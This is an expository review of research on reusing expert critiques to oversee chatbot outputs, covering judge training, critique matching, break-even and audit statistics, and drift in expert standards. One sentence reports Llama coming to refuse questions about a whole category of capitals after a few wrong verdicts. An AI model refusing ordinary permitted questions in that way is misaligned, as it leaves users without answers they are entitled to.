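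Hong and colleagues suspected that such certainty teaches the student to repeat particular words. They measured how much the explanation reduces the teacher's uncertainty,

ΔHₜ = H(π(· | sₜ)) − H(π(· | sₜ, z))

where H is entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next words. They then ignored the 70% of positions with the highest values. This keeps the positions where the explanation makes the teacher consider more alternatives. In one story-writing task, the student was set on judging originality, while the teacher also considered correctness and fidelity.

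The table compares these judges with one trained by reinforcement learning on the annotators' choices alone. All three started from the same 30-billion-parameter model, and the figures are percentages correct on benchmarks not used in training.

| Test | Choices only | Explanations, all positions | Explanations, selected positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 74.1 | 76.7 | 80.5 |
| Factuality | 71.8 | 78.5 | 79.2 |
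| Mathematics (RewardBench v2) | 87.4 | 81.4 | 84.2 |
| Average over both benchmarks | 80.3 | 80.2 | 82.5 |

Explanations helped on tasks where it is hard to decide what matters, but made results worse in mathematics, where everyone agrees that the answer should be right. When positions were not selected, explanations gave no overall advantage. Hong and colleagues compared different shares of ignored positions on these same benchmarks, so the advantage of ignoring 70% may be somewhat overstated.

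These judges learned general habits of assessment from many people. The experiment doesn't show whether training could teach a judge one company's rule about apologising to customers.

Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy*, adapted a judge using a method between a memory and full training. They left the judge's weights unchanged and trained 32 lists of numbers, which the model receives before its written instructions as if they were words. The training data were 9,615 replies by shopping chatbots, each with scores from three annotators for bias, toxicity and personalisation. The data included no comments, and the paper doesn't call the annotators experts.

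Agreement with the annotators improved for all four models on all three scales. With the added numbers, Qwen 3.5 9B, which is small enough for many companies to run themselves, agreed with people more closely than two commercial GPT models did. The toxicity training also partly carried over to ToxiGen, a dataset of isolated statements unrelated to online shopping, though agreement there was lower.

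Much of the original disagreement arose because Llama 3.1 8B had partly reversed the toxicity scale, giving low scores to polite replies. For Qwen 3.5 9B, replacing the short instructions with the annotators' full guidelines raised agreement on toxicity from −0.40 to 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement. The trained numbers did even better, but a company should probably try clearer instructions before asking experts for thousands of scores.

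A developer can remove the 32 lists, as with C3PO's additional weights, but nobody can read them to see what standard the judge has learned, or delete the influence of one annotator's mistaken score. The lists are also specific to one model and one scale, so a company that changes its judge may have to train them again, whereas it could give MemAlign's written guidelines and cases to the new model.

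## When a stored critique fits a new output

Whichever model a company uses as its judge, something has to decide which stored critiques apply to each output. A critique of one output applies to another if four conditions hold:

- The new output has the same fault.
- The same standard applies to it.
- No fact that the expert relied on is different.
- The critique is still current.

None of the systems described so far checks all four separately. Most search for similar text and leave the rest to a language model.

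An expert can usually tell from the question and the answer whether the fault described in a critique is present. Standards are harder to compare, because people can describe different standards in the same words. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar and colleagues asked software practitioners to check a model that picks out well-known names from tweets. All of them wanted the output to be free of hashtags. One wanted no entry for Nike if the tweet contained "#Nike", while another wanted the entry without the symbol. Both got the same automatic check, which looked for the # character and matched only the second person's standard.

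A model can also receive the right standard and fail to follow it. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports a test on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark with physician-written criteria. The researchers left each answer unchanged and had a small language model reverse the criterion, so the model judging the answer should have reversed its verdict. It did so in only 16.8% of pairs in one set and 32.2% in another. The small model may have written some poor opposites, but that is unlikely to explain so many failures.

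Even when two people ask exactly the same question, a critique of one answer may not apply to the other because their contexts can differ. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, collected users' complaints from real conversations with chatbots. One user asked for a pasta recipe and later objected that it should be vegan. A language model classified only 47.9% of the complaints as ones that should apply to everyone who asked the same question, and a person who checked 165 of its decisions found 86.1% correct. Experts' critiques are probably less personal than users' complaints, but a doctor's remark may depend just as much on a fact about one patient.

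A critique can also go out of date but still read like sound advice, as a pharmacist's comment on metformin from before the 2016 labelling change would.

### Similar words, different verdicts

A chatbot might tell the child of a newly diagnosed patient, "With an eGFR of 44, your father can start on the usual dose of metformin with his evening meal." A second answer might be identical except that the eGFR is 54. An embedding will place the two answers very close together, but the pharmacist's critique fits only the first, because she objected to starting metformin at an eGFR between 30 and 45.

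The critique can fit two answers that have hardly a word in common. A man with an eGFR of 38 reads, "Metformin is the standard first choice, and most people begin with one tablet a day." A woman asking about treatment for her mother, who has newly diagnosed diabetes and stage 3b kidney disease, reads, "Give her Glucophage with supper and let her stomach settle before you go up." The critique fits both because Glucophage is a brand of metformin and stage 3b means an eGFR between 30 and 44.

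An embedding represents what a whole text is about, but whether a critique applies can depend on one digit, or on a fact that appears only in the question. Embedding similarity can still find candidate critiques with little compute. A language model could then extract the facts that the critique depends on (here the drug, the eGFR and whether the treatment is new), and an ordinary program could compare them with the critique's limits. The expert must have written those limits down for this to work.

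### The break-even point

Any method of matching will make some mistakes, so a developer needs to know how many are tolerable. Let b be the benefit of a right application and h the cost of a wrong one, in the same units. As before, p is the share of matches that are right. The average gain from applying a critique is pb − (1 − p)h, which is positive if

p > h/(b + h)

If the harm from a wrong application is four times the benefit of a right one (h = 4b), p must exceed 0.8. If it is nineteen times the benefit (h = 19b), p must exceed 0.95.

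The harm from a wrong match depends on what the system does with it. If the system only flags an answer for a pharmacist, a wrong match wastes a minute of her time, and reuse may be worthwhile even when most matches are wrong. If it tells a woman who has taken metformin for six years not to take it, the harm could be far more than 19b. A developer can therefore use loose matches to flag answers but require much closer ones before changing what a patient reads.

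The break-even test should apply to the matches that a looser rule would add, because a looser rule can pass the test overall and still reduce the total gain. In the earlier invented example, 3,420 of the strict rule's 3,800 matches were right, but only 570 of the 1,900 that the looser rule added. If h = b, the break-even point is 0.5, and the looser rule passes with an overall p of 0.7. But the added matches have a p of only 0.3, so the total gain falls from 3,040b to 2,280b. If h = 4b, the looser rule turns a gain of 1,900b into a loss of 2,850b.

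The formula also assumes that the alternative to reuse is to do nothing. If an expert could review the output correctly at a cost c, reuse is the better choice only if

p > 1 − c/(b + h)

With h = 4b and a review that costs half of b, the required p rises from 0.8 to 0.9.

Zhou, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Many Steps into One*, derive a rule of the same form for AI agents that store the results of earlier reasoning. Let a be the accuracy of reasoning afresh, m the number of steps it takes, and L the cost of an error, measured in steps. A stored result that answers in one step is worth using if its accuracy r satisfies

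r > a − (m − 1)/L

For example, if fresh reasoning takes four steps and is right 90% of the time, and an error counts as much as 20 extra steps, the stored result needs to be right only 75% of the time. Models produced these stored results, but the trade-off would be the same for an expert's critique.

### Auditing the matches

An expert has to check some matches to estimate p. Suppose a pharmacist checks 300 at random and finds 30 wrong. The error rate is then 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 14%, so p is probably between 86% and 93%. This is good enough if h = 4b but not if h = 19b, which requires p to be above 95%. Showing that p is that high takes at least 59 checked matches without an error, since a system with p = 95% would get 59 in a row right about 5% of the time.

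Errors tend to cluster by critique, because a system that reads one critique too broadly will misapply it repeatedly. Similarly, a few wrong verdicts led Llama to refuse questions about a whole category of capitals. An average p of 0.9 may therefore mean that the system misapplies every critique one time in ten, or that most critiques always fit and a few never do. If h = 4b and all 380 errors in the invented example came from critiques that never fit, withdrawing those critiques would raise the gain from 1,900b to 3,420b.

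The audit therefore has to sample across many critiques. It is tempting to check matches one critique at a time, because the auditor then has to think through each critique only once. But the twentieth match of a critique usually adds little to what the first few revealed. Statisticians measure this loss with the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is now the number of matches checked per critique and ρ is the correlation between errors that share a critique. If ρ is 0.3, checking 20 matches for each of 15 critiques gives about as much information as 45 independent matches, and the interval around 10% widens to roughly 4% to 22%. Checking two matches for each of 150 critiques is worth about 230, and the interval is roughly 7% to 15%. If some critiques match far more often than others, their results should count for more in the overall estimate.

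An expert who spends two minutes on each match needs ten hours to audit 300 matches, and the developer has to repeat the audit when the chatbot or the matching method changes. A language model could check the matches for much less, but experiments by Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggest that it would be unreliable on some of the critiques that matter most.

They asked two models to revise faulty answers with and without feedback. In one set of answers, a language model had inserted the faults, for instance by reversing a condition in code, and had also written the feedback. In the other set, real users had complained about the answers. The last column of the table shows how often a stronger model, acting as judge, preferred the corrected answer, counting only cases in which the revision with feedback fixed the fault and the one without didn't.

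| Feedback from | Model revising | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Judge preferred the corrected answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% | 54.6% |
| Language model | Qwen3-8B | 42.7% | 77.9% | 80.9% |
| Users | Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Users | Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% | 54% |

Feedback helped both models, and the judge often failed to recognise an improvement that Gemini couldn't make unaided. The results for users' complaints are less certain, because the model that decided whether a revision had fixed the fault agreed only weakly with human checkers (a kappa of 0.24, against 0.81 for the inserted faults). The test also measured whether the revision addressed the complaint, which favours revisions written in response to it. None of the feedback came from experts, and the models used it only on the answer it was about. But an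 expert's critique is valuable largely because it contains something the model doesn't know, and without that knowledge the model has little basis for judging whether the critique applies.

Human auditors have a different weakness. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat et al., 2025) studied people who were assessing GPT-4's answers and knew it was usually but not always right. In one study, 192 crowd workers answered difficult two-choice questions on which GPT-4 was 75% accurate. Those who first read arguments for both answers were more accurate when GPT-4 was wrong, but not overall. In another study, participants became more confident in GPT-4's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong.

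These participants generally lacked expertise in the subject, and a pharmacist should be harder to mislead about metformin. But an auditor who knows that about 90% of matches are right is in much the same position when she sees a critique next to the answer it was matched to. She could guard against this by listing the answer's faults before she sees the critique, though this would slow the audit. The developer could also add some matches known to be wrong. If the auditor catches 32 of 40 of these, she is finding about 80% of errors, so the 30 errors she found among 300 real matches suggest a true error rate of about 12.5% rather than 10%.

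Auditors aren't fully consistent either. *When Objectives and Evaluators Disagree* (2026) reports on an annotator who rated the effects of demographic framing on a model's outputs and unknowingly rated some items twice. The two ratings were identical 54.2% of the time and within one point 86.1% of the time. Judging whether a critique applies is usually simpler, but even a little inconsistency matters when errors are rare. If 2% of matches are wrong and the auditor misjudges 5% of both right and wrong matches, she will report an error rate of about 6.8%. A system with a p of 0.98 would then appear to fall below 0.95. Having a second expert check the matches she rejects would remove many of these false errors.

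### Thresholds with an error guarantee

Some systems set their matching threshold to keep errors below a chosen limit. One is vCache (2025), a semantic cache that stores a language model's answers and returns them to people who ask the same question in other words. No expert writes or checks the answers, but deciding whether a stored answer fits a new question resembles deciding whether a stored critique fits a new output. Cui, Ma and Tang (2026) explain how vCache works and compare it with their own system in *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent*.

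The operator sets δ, the largest acceptable share of requests that receive a wrong stored answer. For each stored answer, vCache estimates how the chance of its being correct depends on s, the similarity between the new question and the old one:

Pr(correct | s) = σ(γ(s − θ))

Here θ is the similarity at which the stored answer is right half the time, and γ controls how steeply the curve rises. vCache fits the curve to earlier uses of the answer that have a label of right or wrong. Since there are usually few of these, it takes a deliberately pessimistic estimate, r(s), of the chance that the answer is wrong. It then reuses the answer with probability

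min(1, δ/r(s))

and otherwise asks the model again. If δ is 1% and r(s) is 5%, it reuses the answer one time in five, so the chance of returning a wrong answer is at most 0.2 × 5%, or 1%. Each time it asks the model again, it can compare the new answer with the stored one and so gains another label.

vCache's guarantee holds only if the curve has the right shape and requests are independent draws from an unchanging stream. vCache also treats the model's new answer as the truth, so a repeated mistake counts as correct. Labels made this way would be useless for critiques, which exist because an expert found the model wrong. Experts would have to supply the labels instead, and vCache doesn't reuse an answer until it has at least four. A store of 500 critiques would therefore need 2,000 expert checks before all of them were in use, four times the number of reviews that produced them.

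The limit is also a share of all requests, not of reused answers alone. On a set of web searches with δ at 1%, vCache reused an answer for about 3.5% of requests, so more than a quarter of the reused answers could have been wrong without exceeding the limit. In practice, its errors reached only 12% to 55% of the limit on the three streams with requests in random order. But the break-even rule depends on the share of matches that are right, which this kind of limit doesn't guarantee.

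A threshold can also become unsafe when the requests change. In one test, a method learned a single threshold from the first tenth of a stream of requests and kept it fixed. The stream's topics arrived one after another rather than mixed, and the error rate ended at 11 to 12.5 times the limit. vCache stayed within the limit on that stream, but exceeded the limit in one of the 15 combinations of stream and limit tested.

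Surplus, the system by Cui and colleagues, stayed within the limit in all 15. It shares labels among different wordings of the same question, so a new entry doesn't start from nothing. It also audits at random. When it is about to reuse an answer, it asks the model instead with probability φ, and counts the audits in which the stored answer would have been wrong. If there are A of these, its estimate of how many wrong answers it has already given out is

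A(1 − φ)/φ

With φ at 5%, each error found in an audit represents an estimated 19 that reached users. The estimate is correct on average regardless of the order in which requests arrive, because the system chooses which ones to audit at random. When the estimated errors exceed the limit, Surplus reuses fewer answers. Random auditing is the part of these systems that would transfer best to expert critiques, though experts would have to do the audits.

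### Retiring outdated critiques

Audits can also reveal that a critique has gone out of date, but it matters how the system keeps score. Some agent memories add a point when a stored item helps and subtract one when it fails. If a change in the facts lowers an item's accuracy from 95% to 75%, the item still gains more points than it loses, and the system may never drop it. Zhou and colleagues calculate that a failure should count

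ln(0.25/0.05) / ln(0.95/0.75) ≈ 6.8

times as much as a success to detect this particular change quickly. In their tests on questions whose answers changed over time, systems that gave successes and failures equal weight returned 7 to 13.5 times as many outdated answers as their own method, which also required a stored item to prove itself before use.

Critiques that rarely match anything are much harder to test. To distinguish an acceptable accuracy r₁ from an unacceptable r₀, with a risk δ of trusting a bad item, takes about

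ln(1/δ) / KL(r₁ ‖ r₀)

checks, where KL again measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. For accuracies of 0.95 and 0.8 and a risk of 5%, this is about 32. If a critique matches 100 answers a month and an expert audits a tenth of them, that takes a little over three months. If it matches two answers a month, it takes more than 13 years, and the medical advice may well change first. This calculation counts only the results of checks. A pharmacist can also read a rare critique, see whether its limits are stated and correct, and decide to trust it on that basis.

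### Experts who change their minds

An expert's standard may change even when the facts don't. Shankar and colleagues called this criteria drift after watching nine practitioners grade the model that picked names from tweets. Five of them wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two at first rejected any output containing something that wasn't a proper noun, but later decided that it was enough for most entries to be proper nouns. One of these two gave some outputs bad grades without thinking they were bad, to be consistent with earlier grades. Another participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

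A critique of the first few outputs may therefore reflect a standard that its author has since abandoned. Participants used the tool for at most 40 minutes, and most worked on a task the researchers had chosen, so some of the drift may have come from unfamiliarity. A pharmacist with years of practice should have firmer standards. But Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have ended the drift, because people's criteria depended on which outputs they saw.

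In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 researchers at Duke University rate a research idea in their field and rate it again later, typically after about three weeks. Their overall ratings agreed only moderately, with an intraclass correlation of 0.586, where 1 is perfect agreement. The average rating rose by 0.44 points out of 10, which wasn't statistically significant. Despite the paper's title, this looks more like inconsistent individuals than a shared change of standard. The importance the researchers gave to qualities such as originality and clarity didn't change detectably, which is a hopeful sign for critiques that give reasons. But their ratings of some individual qualities, including clarity, were even less consistent than their overall ratings.

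Zhang and colleagues also adjusted an LLM judge to fit the first ratings and used it to select AI-generated ideas for the second round. These ideas scored 0.29 points higher than the first selection. Ratings of the unchanged idea rose by more than that, so the improvement disappeared once the researchers corrected for the rise. Each person rated only one unchanged idea, so the correction is imprecise and doesn't rule out a small real improvement.

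Mixing some old outputs into every new round of expert review would still be sensible. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a rhetorical device in research papers, similarly included hidden repeats, and its two annotators gave the same label again on 61 and 67 of 80. One of them marked 5.6% of recent items as annoying in one batch and 10.0% in another, labelled on a different day. If an expert becomes consistently harsher or more lenient on old outputs, the critiques from that earlier period need rechecking.

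### Choosing what experts read next

Outputs without a reliable match still need attention, and experts can read only a few of them. Mirrokni, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Edit Discovery in Human–AI Interactions*, look for the outputs that an editor would change, where the editor may be an expert or a more capable AI system. Let η(z) be the probability that the editor would change output z, and c(z) the cost of the review. Given a budget and a limit on the share of reviews that end without a change, the best policy sends an output to the editor if

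η(z) > α + βc(z)

A stricter limit on unnecessary reviews raises α, and a tighter budget raises β. With α at 0.3 and β at 0.02 per minute, the policy selects an answer that takes five minutes to review if the chance of a change is above 40%. An answer that takes 20 minutes needs a chance above 70%, so long and complicated answers may go unread.

In practice, nobody knows η(z) in advance, and the system learns whether an answer needed changing only if the editor reads it. The algorithm by Mirrokni and colleagues updates its estimates from these reviews. It keeps to the budget and limits unnecessary reviews over time, but it can't measure how many necessary changes it misses. On four sets of reasoning and factual questions, it balanced cost and errors better than asking a language model which answers to send to the editor. The researchers could count the misses in this test because they knew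 in advance which answers needed changing. The test did not show how the method would work with a team of specialists.

For feedback reuse, the selection rule should also account for expected harm, because it values a minor correction as much as correcting a dangerous dose. It would also tend to select familiar faults, because those are the easiest to predict, but stored critiques may already cover them. A developer could leave out answers with a trusted match and have experts spend part of their time on a random sample of the rest. That sample would also let the developer estimate how many faults the selection rule misses.

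### Failures that nobody has criticised yet

The main objection to feedback reuse is that it can't catch a kind of failure no expert has criticised, and a new version of a chatbot may make different mistakes. Greater coverage could even make oversight worse if the people in charge take it as a sign that experts have looked at everything.

The usual reply is that reuse saves experts from repeating corrections, so they have more time to look for new failures. Suppose ten of the next 10,000 answers share a fault that nobody has criticised. If experts review 500 answers at random, each of the ten has a 5% chance of being included, so the chance of seeing at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, though experts may still miss the fault when they read it. If reuse lets them review 1,000, the chance of seeing one rises to 65%. They could also review only answers that don't match a stored critique.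 If there are 6,000 of these and they include all ten faulty answers, 500 random reviews give a 58% chance. But a new fault can also occur in an answer that matches an old critique, so experts should still read some of those.

Some evidence supports parts of this reply. Practitioners in Shankar and colleagues' study came up with new criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output. Ye and Benton's reward models recovered the whole gap only after learning from critiques of later outputs, though a language model stood in for the expert. The most direct evidence comes from REVA, where instructors seem to have spent the time they saved on further corrections. But the study didn't count how many of these concerned errors nobody had pointed out before.

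CataractBot offers less support for the claim that reuse saves time, since it added to doctors' work in its pilot. Auditing matches would also take up some of any time saved.

Language models might help with the search. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) describes drawing new grading criteria from a model's outputs during training. The list of criteria grew as new weaknesses appeared, and came to include one against needless detail. *RubricCraft* (2026) derives criteria from differences between several attempts at the same task, without a user's grades. An expert could use such differences as hints about where to look, but they won't reveal a mistake that appears in every attempt. For example, if the chatbot always gives a starting dose at an eGFR of 38, its answers won't differ on that point.

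None of these studies tested the whole reply. A full test would need to compare two teams of experts working the same number of hours, only one of which reuses feedback, and count the new kinds of failure each team finds.
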